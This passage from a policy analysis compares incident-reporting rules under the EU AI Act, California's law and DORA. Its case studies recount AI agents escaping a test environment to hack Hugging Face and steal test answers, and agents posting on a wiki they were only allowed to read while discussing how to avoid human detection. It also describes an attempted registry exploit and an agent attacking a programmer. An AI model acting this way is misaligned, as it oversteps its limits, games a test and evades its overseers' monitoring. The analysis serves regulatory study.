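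AI laws have adopted little of this. The main US exception is California's deception trigger, which New York and Illinois have largely copied. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches but mostly leaves companies to record near misses themselves. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), a company may also have to update its Model Report, the document in which it describes a model's risks to the AI Office, after a near miss. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss eventually, but the near miss itself does not start a deadline.

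### Hugging Face, July 2026

| | Hugging Face | German-language wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | Around May and June 2026 | May 2026 |
| How the public learned of it | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Outside researchers published it on 11 September |
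| Formal report to the AI Office | Yes | Accounts conflict | No, as of 18 September |

The July incident began as an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a closed environment (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to. About 1,200 agents took part over five days (Benton, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*).

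Hugging Face bore real costs, so the event was not strictly harmless. But the financial damage was limited and nobody suffered physical injury, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws. Arnold and Llerena test the event against the remaining one, deception, which has three conditions:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
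- **This happened outside a test designed to elicit it.** OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the event arguably meets this condition.
- **It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with limited damage is a long way from 50 deaths or a billion dollars.

Even if each of the three conditions independently had a 60% chance of being met, all three would be met only about 22% of the time. Arnold and Llerena add that a company often needs more information to tell whether the conditions are met, and that reports are supposed to produce that information. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape of this kind had clearly met the state laws' definition by the end of November.

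OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch for the view that the AI Act arguably did not cover the attack, but the subtitle of the cited article calls the incident reportable.

A duty to report is easiest to establish through the Code, which OpenAI has signed. A break-in at another company fits the ordinary meaning of a serious cybersecurity breach, and under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include such breaches. But the guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta point out, and the Act itself requires one of the four harms it lists. In the Hugging Face case, the harms that might qualify are serious harm to property and, if the agents reached personal data, a breach of data protection duties.

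Bastians and Herbosch's doubts concern future incidents, and a similar one could fall outside the duty. If an engineer had stopped the same agents ten minutes after they left the test environment, before they reached anyone, OpenAI would still have lost control of its models in the same way, and an authority could have learned much the same lesson. But the incident would have involved no victim, no breach of anyone else's systems and nothing resembling one of the four harms.

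It is less clear how the authorities first heard of the breach. Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament who led its work on AI, said that they learned of it mainly from a company blog, according to Captain Compliance's *EU AI Act Enforcement Powers Activate*. This could be true even if there was a formal report, as long as the blog came first. In October the AI Office sent questions to OpenAI. It also sent questions to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had decided that the documents both companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have said publicly which provision the original report was made under. A company may also report an incident without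 accepting that it was required to.

### The wiki, spring 2026

The second incident to become public happened before the first and did less damage. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a dormant 25-year-old German-language site for programmers, as a message board. They left some 18,000 posts, although OpenAI had allowed them only to read the site. According to the Nightingale Collective, a research group that Benton cites, the agents shared answers and discussed how to avoid human detection.

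OpenAI called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning the models had acted against their developer's intentions. The company said that neither it nor other AI companies had a clear standard for reporting such cases. Its leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which draws on Reuters.

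Press accounts disagree on whether OpenAI sent the AI Office a report about the wiki. The Next Web wrote on 7 September that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed such a report but would not disclose its date. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI", which could refer to either incident.

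If there was a report, its date matters a lot, because the Act forbids "undue delay" and the agents' activity went back to the spring.

Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, compares the wiki with each harm in Article 3(49) and finds that none applies. Nobody died or fell ill, no critical infrastructure stopped, and no published account points to a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Harm to property is the only arguable item, but Hennis thinks posts on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm. He describes this as his own inference from the text, and no regulator has ruled on it. The Next Web similarly found no reporting deadline in the Code that obviously fits unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence.

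On the opposite reading, losing control is serious in itself. Benton counts "misalignment incidents" among the serious incidents that providers must report, and Regnier said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". Most people would use the word "serious" this way, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results and does not mention control.

Property damage is a better argument for bringing the wiki within the Act. A dormant volunteer site has almost no purchase price, so the cost of a few hours spent deleting posts might exceed 5% of that price, the threshold in the Commission's draft guidance. But the harm was tiny, so the draft's other factors weigh against this argument.

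The category of cybersecurity breaches does not fit this incident well either. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) describes the wiki as a site that anyone can edit, so the rule the agents broke was mainly OpenAI's own.

The narrow reading is more convincing as law, but it leads to a poor result, because an authority would want to know about thousands of posts in which agents discuss how to avoid their supervisors. California's deception trigger fits the wiki better than it fits Hugging Face, because advice on avoiding detection looks more like a technique to subvert a developer's monitoring. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be a serious obstacle.

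### RubyGems, May 2026

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software written in the Ruby language. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv reported a week later that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

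OpenAI and the researchers therefore disagree about what happened, which has to be settled before the law can be applied. If OpenAI's account is complete, no rule should cover the event. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack. If the attack failed, it was a near miss, and the Code would not require a separate report on it.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly, because the Hugging Face incident was its most serious known incident. That would be a reasonable legal position under the current text. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster, but it can change that framework at any time.

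A rule for events without harm would need a standard of evidence. The Code's test of "reasonable likelihood" could also apply to attempted attacks. A provider would then have to report credible outside evidence of an attempt even if its own records neither confirmed nor refuted it. Otherwise, a provider with poor records would have to report less than one with good records.

Outsiders uncovered the RubyGems incident, and researchers brought the wiki to public attention. In both cases the evidence was on somebody else's website. Hennis points out that the Code lists checking public forums and software repositories as one way a provider may monitor its models after release. Such monitoring could have revealed the wiki posts, but the Code does not require it.

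### Models that have not been released

All of this assumes that the AI Act applies to the models involved. The Act has an exemption for research, testing and development, and Article 55's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it had never released.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

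An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as the Commission believes happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report.

Scannell can rely on the exemption, which is legally binding. The Commission can point to Recital 115, which covers incidents during development, but a recital cannot override an article.

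The Hugging Face case may not settle the question, because the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, seems to have been public already. The AI Office could therefore claim authority over the incident through that model alone.

The Commission's position also has some odd consequences. Reporting would depend on where an escaped agent happened to go. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so that breach counts, but the same behaviour directed at Australia's Medicare portal might not. In a further incident in July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to Benton. That might not count either, because it is unclear whether it affected anyone outside the company. The theft of an unreleased model's weights might not have to be reported because the model would not have escaped from a test, even though those weights might be the most dangerous thing the company owned.

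California's law applies whether or not a company has released its model, but an unreleased model could meet very few of its triggers. The EU has a lower threshold, but it may not apply to unreleased models.

Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to focus more on unreleased models. Developers will often be the first to use their own models, their internal versions will usually be more capable than the public ones, and they may run them with fewer safeguards. All three were true of the Hugging Face test.

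The argument against requiring an urgent report every time a model misbehaves in a test is that tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour. A laboratory that deliberately tempts a model to cheat will see it cheat. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for much of this material, and would let companies anonymise and combine their findings.

An immediate report seems reasonable when a model acts on systems outside the company or when someone takes its weights. Most other test results could go into a periodic summary. The same requirements would then apply whether or not the company had released the model, which seems right because a victim would be harmed either way.

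### Where the list would end

The main objection to requiring reports of events that harmed no one is that the requirement has no natural limit. A rule based on deaths or hospital stays covers a limited number of events, but almost any event could have led to harm if a few other things had also gone wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million contains something that might conceivably help someone build a weapon. The provider would have to report 100 events a day, nearly all involving people with no plan to build one.

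A short, closed list of events can limit what providers must report when there is no harm to set that limit. Providers would report the three events that Gomez and colleagues select even without confirmed harm, and would report anything else only after harm occurred or a rate rose. A provider could not then be at fault for failing to imagine how an odd but trivial output might have caused harm.

Arnold and Llerena prefer a wider test, based on the information most likely to change what the government or the public understands about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures. They would also keep the reports light and let regulators adjust the scope over time. Their test describes well what an authority wants to know, but if it were a legal trigger, a company would have to predict what would surprise an official. It would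 work better as a guide for writing the list or deciding what belongs in the periodic summaries.

Even a closed list can be very long in practice if its items are vague. A coding agent that edits a file after its user told it not to has, in some sense, escaped control, and this may happen thousands of times a day. Each item therefore needs a minimum of its own:

- **Stolen weights:** an unauthorised copy exists outside the provider's systems. No further minimum is necessary, because one copy is enough.
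- **Help with weapons:** the model gave someone outside the company instructions that a specialist considers a real advance on what is freely available. This leaves out internal tests, blocked answers and textbook chemistry.
- **Loss of control:** the model acted against its developer's restrictions on a system that belongs to someone else, or evaded the developer's monitoring for more than a set time.

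With these minimums, the Hugging Face breach and the wiki would both be reportable, and whether RubyGems was reportable would depend on the evidence. The coding agent's mistake would not be reportable, as long as the file belonged to the user who had given the agent access. A regulator would still have to decide how long a model must evade monitoring before the incident is reportable, and some providers would probably understate the time to stay below that threshold.

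A closed list also misses events that nobody thought of when it was written. Few people drafting a list in 2025, for example, would have thought to include agents that leave one another messages on an abandoned wiki. The World Health Organization's rules include questions for diseases that are not on their list, such as whether an outbreak is unusual and whether it might spread across borders. Covid-19 was not on the list when it appeared, so only the questions could cover it. An AI regulator could include similar questions, or could have the power to add an item to its list quickly after the first case.

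## Proposed criteria compared on the same cases

Most published proposals for AI incident reporting describe what a report should contain but don't specify which events need one. The main exception is the escalation framework of Gomez and colleagues, a series of tests that ends in a definite decision. Their framework, DORA, the EU's AI rules and California's law do not fully agree on any of the six cases compared here.

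### Proposals about the content of reports

The 29 "criteria" in the OECD's common reporting framework are items on a form, not tests that an incident must pass. Perset and colleagues began with 88 items from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. They kept an item if it appeared in at least three of the four, or if it added an essential detail that the others missed. Seven of the 29 are mandatory. Anyone may use the form, for hazards as well as incidents, and each country decides how to respond. The framework therefore doesn't determine whether the provider of the chatbot that gives wrong answers about medicines has to report to anyone.

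In *AI Incidents* (2025), Dixon and Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also define standard components for a report, including the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, who was affected, and the circumstances. Unlike the OECD, they take a position on what companies should have to report, and their threshold is about as low as possible. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase want mandatory reports of all incidents, however mild, and of near misses. If 40,000 users a month get a wrong answer about two drugs, most of those answers could be reportable because they harmed somebody or might have.

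Wei and Heim studied nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found several ways to define what is reportable. A regulator can ask for any possible problem, list specific types of incident, or set a threshold based on outcomes, on how a system behaved, or on broken procedures. The AI Act relies on outcomes, while California's deception trigger relies mainly on how the model behaved. Wei and Heim think it is unclear which approach suits AI, so they propose no threshold.

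Vague criteria can let companies dispute what they have to report. When American rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the same fault that the regulator had identified.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template as a starting point for making existing ones consistent. They treat the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an open problem, so their template has no threshold either. Their comparison of earlier templates shows two ways a form can undermine a threshold. The European Commission's template covers mainly harm to users, while the OECD's lets people name other groups, such as children or businesses. Many of the women whose photos Grok altered were not using Grok, so a form limited to users would leave them out. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest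 making the number of people harmed optional at first, because a company may not know it yet. That is reasonable, but a threshold based on this number cannot be applied until the company reports it.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) is narrower. It would require companies to notify the US government of incidents that meet its definition, with the aim of improving security and safety procedures. The wrong drug answers would hardly count as a threat to national security, no matter how many patients they hurt.

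### Eight gates and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues wrote their criteria for one decision, which is whether an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, describe the aim as isolating the incidents that need cross-border coordination. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Escalate:** countries need to coordinate their response.
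- **Alert:** countries should share information, or support one that cannot cope alone.
- **Discard:** no international response is needed, although the company or a national authority may still have to act.

An assessor takes each incident through eight gates in a fixed order:

1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, the incident stays in the process while investigators look for more.
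2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude fields such as defence. If the system is excluded, discard.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have the weights of a dangerous model got out, without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? If any answer is yes, escalate at once.
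4. Does the incident share a root cause with an earlier one? If so, rate the harm of the whole group together. The earlier incident must be recent: about 30 days for a technical cause such as the same model, 60 for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 in any one of them? If both, escalate.
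6. Does cross-border spread call for international coordination? If so, escalate, or in milder cases send an alert.
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? If both, send an alert. Otherwise, discard.

The severity scale at the fifth gate has five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Minor harm is limited and easy to repair, substantial harm needs intervention, and severe harm is serious and may last. Catastrophic harm is widespread and potentially irreversible, and includes death and the failure of major infrastructure. Assessors rate an incident separately in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms.

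Gomez and colleagues chose these gates from 27 candidates. Of DORA's six thresholds, only geographical spread became a gate of its own.

The detailed questions for the sixth gate are looser than its heading. The first is whether harm is confirmed in two or more jurisdictions, and a yes leads directly to escalation, regardless of severity. If the chatbot's advice made one person in Spain and another in Poland sick for a day, the incident would be escalated, so the gate has the same weakness as DORA's two-country threshold.

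The seventh gate requires an estimate of how much harm is permanent. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four layers: stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring the model and its data, and returning society to its earlier state. For each layer, the assessor estimates D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, on a scale from 0 to 1. If thieves have a copy of a model's weights and nobody can get it back, D is 1 for control. It is then automatically 1 for the two later layers, because restoring them requires control. D also appears in a formula for the overall damage:

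damage = (cost per person or organisation affected × number affected × D) + cost of reaching a new normal

If an incident costs each of 1,000 firms 50,000 euros, a fifth of the damage is permanent, and adapting costs another 2 million, the result is 12 million euros. The formula only illustrates the idea. On the first day, the assessor uses the worst value of D that fits the early reports and corrects it later.

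The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping options open is valuable when damage may be irreversible and the facts are uncertain. An authority can lower a rating that was too high, but it may lose its chance to act if the rating was too low. But "the worst value that fits" gives the assessor a lot of freedom, because early reports about almost any chatbot failure are consistent with some permanent harm to somebody.

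Providers could not operate all eight gates by themselves. At the fourth gate, a company can tell whether two incidents involved the same model. But noticing that chatbots from three companies are all encouraging delusions requires someone to see reports from all three that describe the harm in the same terms. Gomez and colleagues conclude that triggers cannot work without agreed definitions and usable data. The need for these is the best argument for the OECD's form, even though the form has no threshold.

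### The test on ten incidents

To test the framework, Gomez and colleagues applied it to ten incidents in the style of a security team's tabletop exercise. For each incident, they asked whether it would have escalated, at which gate, and on what evidence. They then changed details, such as the number of countries involved, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
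|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers linked to China use Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity level 4 |
| Grok users make sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Irreversible harm, including deaths, that crosses borders |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign with AI-written news | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 for the linked incidents together |
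| The Pravda network plants disinformation for use as training data | Escalate | Level 4 to 5, and hard to remove from the models |
| Researchers get into Moltbook's exposed database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publishes an attack on a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Could be severe if agents did it widely |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
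| The Israeli army reportedly uses AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use is out of scope |
| OpenAI does not alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | The system might have helped detect the attacker but did not cause the attack |

Five incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The discarded incidents included the Israeli targeting systems, whose harm Gomez and colleagues estimated at level 5, the highest in the set, although the army disputes how the reports describe the systems. It is unclear why this incident failed the second gate, since under that gate's instructions the framework excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues suggest recording such cases and referring them to another body.

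The ricin plot raises a similar problem at the first gate. Under the framework's own rule, an incident should stay in the process even if the evidence of AI's role is weak. If a model's help had been confirmed, the plot would have qualified for immediate escalation at the third gate. Gomez and colleagues consider adding a "hold for investigation" status, which seems sensible because the police hold most of the evidence in a terrorism case.

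The influence campaign qualified for escalation because the assessors rated several incidents as a group, but investigators linked some of them only months or years later. A strict 90-day limit could have kept those incidents out of the group, and the framework has no rule for reopening a period that has passed.

The test exposes gaps like these well, but it cannot measure how often the framework reaches the right decision. There is no independent list of incidents that should be escalated, so Gomez and colleagues had to judge their own results. Two of the five escalations also overlap, because the Pravda network was part of the wider Russian campaign. The researchers acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might decide differently, and they would like to repeat the exercise with people outside the project.

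### Why two large harms stopped at level 3

When Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's figures, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm from chatbots reached level 4 in any single category. Both should have passed the severity gate easily, since regulators in twelve jurisdictions investigated the images and the psychological harm included reported deaths.

Those figures describe tangible outcomes. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity can't be measured by a death toll or a sum of money, so an assessor has to estimate them from indirect signs. Several ratings of 3 also do not add up to a 4.

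The categories overlap, so fixing this by treating level 3 in three categories as level 4 would partly count the same harm three times. For example, a fake nude picture of a classmate is toxic content, a violation of rights and a breach of privacy, whereas a theft of money that ruins somebody might fall into only one category.

Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how the two cases escalated. In the short version of their paper, they attribute the escalation to the severity gate, because rating many small harms together raised the total. In the main text of the long version, they attribute it to the sixth gate, cross-border spread, and call the severity gate "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. In their appendix, they rate the images at level 3 overall but the psychological harm at level 4, which would have been enough to escalate the case at the fifth gate.

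If the sixth gate alone decides whether an incident escalates, an image generator available in only one country could harm each victim as much as one available in several, without the incident escalating. That is acceptable in a framework for international coordination, but it would be a serious gap in a national reporting law based on the framework.

### Six cases under four tests

The cases in the table below involve one provider with 800 million weekly users, many of them in the EU. The provider has signed the Code of Practice, and its models are large and recent enough for the duties in the EU and California to apply.

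To fit these cases, the DORA column counts users as clients and the chatbot as a critical service. It also drops the requirement that an incident compromise the security of the firm's systems, because most of the cases would not meet it. A dagger (†) marks a verdict reached here by applying a rule's wording to the case. Unmarked verdicts come from the stress test or from the legal analyses of the Hugging Face breach.

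| Case | DORA, transposed | AI Act with the Code | SB 53 | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is down for three hours | Major† | No† | No† | Discard† |
| 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania | Major, permanently† | Not the rate, only individual cases of serious harm† | No† | Escalate |
| Users make millions of sexualised images of real people | Major† | Probably, if the images count together† | No† | Escalate |
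| A user dies, and the provider denies that the chatbot was to blame | Major once there is press coverage and a large legal bill† | Yes, if a link is reasonably likely† | No† | Escalate or discard, depending on the version† |
| The provider releases a flattering update and withdraws it within days | Major† | No, unless it seriously harmed someone† | No† | Alert, or escalate if grouped with similar harms† |
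| A model breaks into another company's systems during a test | No† | Yes, but disputed for unreleased models | Probably not | Alert, or escalate if the developer lost control† |

The transposed DORA test classifies five of the six cases as major, so it barely distinguishes between them. Even a rare fault in a service of this size can affect more than 100,000 people in several Member States, which meets two thresholds. Requiring an incident to meet two thresholds filters out many incidents at banks but would filter out almost none at this provider.

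Some of the reasons are also odd. The case of the images qualifies as major because of the press coverage, the duration and the spread across countries, without any count of victims. The death qualifies because reporters wrote about it and the provider hired lawyers. Only the break-in does not qualify, because an internal test is not a critical service.

The disagreement about the outage matters least, because outages are rarely dangerous and the EU's rules for cloud companies may already require a report. It would matter more if a hospital depended on the model, but then the hospital would notice the failure first.

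The signs of psychosis or mania are reportable under both DORA and the Gomez framework, but they would be reportable every week, which is the problem tolerance limits are meant to solve. The case Gomez and colleagues tested also included reported deaths and hospital stays, so signs in conversations alone might not lead to escalation.

The most important difference between the criteria concerns the death. The Code requires a report on reasonable suspicion, but under the transposed DORA test the provider may have nothing to report until it incurs large legal costs. This difference could matter little in practice, because a provider may first hear of a death from the family's lawyers. But if a doctor or relative writes to the company earlier, only the Code clearly requires it to act on the letter.

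Under the Gomez framework, the result for the death depends on which version an assessor follows. In the flowchart, level 4 harm is enough for escalation. In the short paper, the harm must also spread across borders, so an assessor would probably discard a death in one country. The level of a single death is also unclear, because the scale mentions death only as part of widespread, catastrophic harm. An assessor could avoid both problems by grouping the death with similar ones at the fourth gate.

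The outcome for the flattering update also depends on grouping. Considered alone, the update is a near miss at most, because the provider withdrew it and nobody has confirmed serious harm. But Gomez and colleagues name flattery as one of the shared causes of psychological harm from chatbots. Because that harm is continuous, there will always be a related case within the last 90 days, and every flattering update could escalate as part of the group. Neither the EU nor California requires a report on the update. That is defensible if reports are for accountability, since the company corrected its mistake quickly, but if they are for learning, other companies lose information that could help them avoid the same mistake.

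Whether the third gate applies to the break-in depends on what counts as losing control. The gate applies if the developer lacks a "confirmed ability" to correct or shut down its system. Gomez and colleagues decided that the coding agent did not meet this condition, because somebody could still have intervened. By the same reasoning, the break-in would only lead to an alert, since the developer could presumably have stopped its agents once it noticed them. A stricter assessor might say that a developer has no confirmed ability to stop agents if it doesn't know where they are. This stricter reading seems closer to the gate's purpose, which is to prompt action while there is still time.

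*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report of nineteen similar events in ten test runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The reporting duties in the EU and California fall on the company that developed the model, so an institute that only tested it would not have to report such events.

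SB 53 does not clearly require a report in any of the six cases. These cases alone are not a fair test of the law, because none involves the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses it mainly targets. But the AI Act would also require a report of a disaster that size. California's high threshold therefore spares companies and officials many reports, but a regulator that already had the EU's rules would gain little by adding it.

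Some of the gaps behind these verdicts on the EU and California also exist elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, and found three gaps that Gomez and colleagues had also identified. The rules have no way to add up related incidents that are each below the threshold, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate an incident because its harm would be permanent. Two people worked on both studies, so the findings are not fully independent. A rule for adding up related incidents would remove the uncertainty about the images under the EU's rules, and a duty to report near misses could cover the flattering update even if it had not seriously harmed anyone.

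## The risks of reporting too much and too little

Any reporting threshold leads to some over-reporting, where the authority receives reports of events that don't need its attention, and some under-reporting, where it isn't told about events that do. How much of each a rule should tolerate depends on the burden of reporting an event and the consequences of not reporting it, both of which are very different for an authority and a provider.

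### When a report is worth sending

Suppose that a report costs c, that reporting a truly serious event averts a loss of L, and that reporting anything else averts nothing. If an event has a probability p of being serious, a report averts a loss of p × L on average. It is worth sending when that is more than it costs:

p > c ÷ L

If c is 1 and L is 50, the authority wants reports of every event with more than a 2% chance of being serious.

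A provider weighs the decision differently. A report costs it more, because lawyers have to check the text and an investigation, a lawsuit or bad press may follow. The loss that the report averts would fall mostly on other people, so the provider's main risk in not reporting is a penalty. If a report costs the provider 10, the penalty is 100, and the chance of being caught is one in five, the expected penalty for not reporting a serious event is 20. The provider then reports only events that are more than 50% likely to be serious. It doesn't have to be especially dishonest to do this, because a vague rule lets it decide that doubtful cases are not reportable.

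In the running example, each of the month's 110 hospital cases had about a 9% chance of having been caused by the chatbot. By these figures, the authority would want all 110 cases reported, but the provider would report none.

Each extra report also becomes a greater burden on the authority as its queue fills. While its staff have time to spare, an extra report takes only an hour to read. Once they are fully occupied, reading one report means leaving another unread. If the unread one had a 10% chance of being serious, the expected loss from skipping it is 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. The 110 hospital cases would then fall just short. The provider that sent the surplus reports bears none of this extra loss, so it has little reason to hold back if it fears penalties.

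| Who decides | Cost of a report | Expected cost of silence about a serious event | Reports worth sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority with time to spare | 1 | 50 | Above 2% |
| Authority with a full queue | 5 | 50 | Above 10% |
| Provider in the example | 10 | 20 | Above 50% |
| Provider with cheap reports and a heavy penalty | 1 | 200 | Above 0.5% |

The numbers are invented, and the model is simplified. It uses the same L for every serious event, although the theft of a dangerous AI model's weights could do thousands of times more harm than an incident that puts one person in hospital. With an L that large, almost any suspicion is worth reporting. The model also gives no value to reports of near misses that prevent no immediate harm but teach engineers something. Still, it shows why the same rule can produce too many reports from one company and too few from another.

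### DORA's first year

The figures from DORA's first year could be a sign of over-reporting. Most of the 3,383 major incidents that the ESAs counted in 2025 did little measurable damage. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients. 58% affected fewer than 1,000 transactions, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million. About half cost the firm little or nothing. Reputation, the vaguest criterion, played a part in about 16%.

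The supervisors' explanation is that firms often contained the damage by detecting problems early, applying quick technical fixes and using safeguards that stopped failures from spreading. On this view, an incident that affected 300 clients might have affected 300,000 at a slower firm.

This explanation is plausible for some incidents, but it doesn't fit the rules well. DORA's thresholds mostly measure what happened, so a firm that contains a failure within minutes usually has nothing to report. Incidents most often qualified as major because of their duration and downtime, together with the numbers of clients, counterparts and transactions affected. An incident that lasts more than a day was, in at least one sense, not contained quickly. Some incidents may have affected few clients for other reasons, for example because the system failed in the middle of the night.

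The competing explanation is that the thresholds are too low. Two hours of downtime with a small effect in a second country is enough to require a report, even if hardly any client notices. But a few clients can make up a large share of a small firm's business, and the ESAs' figures do not show what share of each firm's clients an incident affected. The supervisors also could not fully correct quality problems in the data on clients and costs.

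Supervisors could test both explanations with the records firms must keep of smaller incidents. If incidents that just missed the thresholds did about as much damage as those that just met them, the thresholds would separate incidents more or less at random.

Even if the thresholds are too low, the number of reports seems manageable. The average firm reported 0.18 major incidents a year, or one every five or six years. If the total were divided equally among the 27 Member States, each would receive about 125 a year, or two or three a week. A supervisor can read that many, though the real distribution is certainly less even.

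Incident totals are a poor guide to safety. One firm inflated the count for its whole sector, trade repositories and similar data services, by applying the criteria differently for much of the year. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) infers from the ESAs' findings that a high count may reflect good detection and reporting more than fragile systems. The same would be true of AI, so a regulator that ranked model providers by how few incidents they reported would probably put the one that looked hardest for harm last.

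### One failure, dozens of reports

Some of the reports under DORA come from many banks reporting the same failure. Small banks in the same group often share a supplier for their core systems, and each bank for which a failure counts as major must report it. The ESAs write that a single failure can generate dozens of related incidents. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped T2, a central payment system in Europe, for about ten hours, and the number of reports rose visibly that month. It rose again in April, when a blackout cut off bank branches and card terminals across Spain and Portugal.

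A general-purpose model could multiply reports far more. Suppose 5,000 products use the same model, an update makes it get drug doses wrong, and 3% of the companies behind those products notice. If each of them had to report, the authority would receive 150 reports of one fault. The first few would be very useful, because they would show that the fault was real and did not come from one company's own instructions. The hundredth would add little and might delay the reading of a report about an unrelated danger. In the model of reporting, each duplicate averts a smaller loss than the one before, while the burden of reading it grows.

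The AI Act mostly avoids this problem by placing the duty to report on the model's provider. But this means the companies most likely to hear from victims often have no duty to tell anyone, so a fault in 5,000 products could instead produce no reports.

### Two regulators with surplus reports

Payment firms in the EU have had to report major incidents since 2018, under rules that inspired DORA's. The European Banking Authority (EBA) reviewed the reports after two years. Its *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020) reports that about 95% of them concerned operational failures, many of them temporary glitches or failures of minor processes that barely affected anyone. The thresholds also missed some security incidents that supervisors wanted to know about.

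The EBA proposed changes to reduce some kinds of reports and capture more attacks. Firms had been required to report any incident that affected transactions worth 5 million euros, even if it met no other criterion, and the EBA wanted to raise that threshold to 15 million. It expected this to remove 30% of the reports that firms sent because of that criterion alone. It also proposed raising a lower threshold, which counted only in combination with other criteria, from 100,000 to 500,000 euros. Operational failures that stopped payments would have to last more than an hour before certain criteria applied. To catch more attacks, the EBA added a criterion for security breaches.

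Banks replied that a threshold of 15 million euros was still too low. One *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines* argued that large banks would reach it during short, harmless interruptions, and suggested 25 million.

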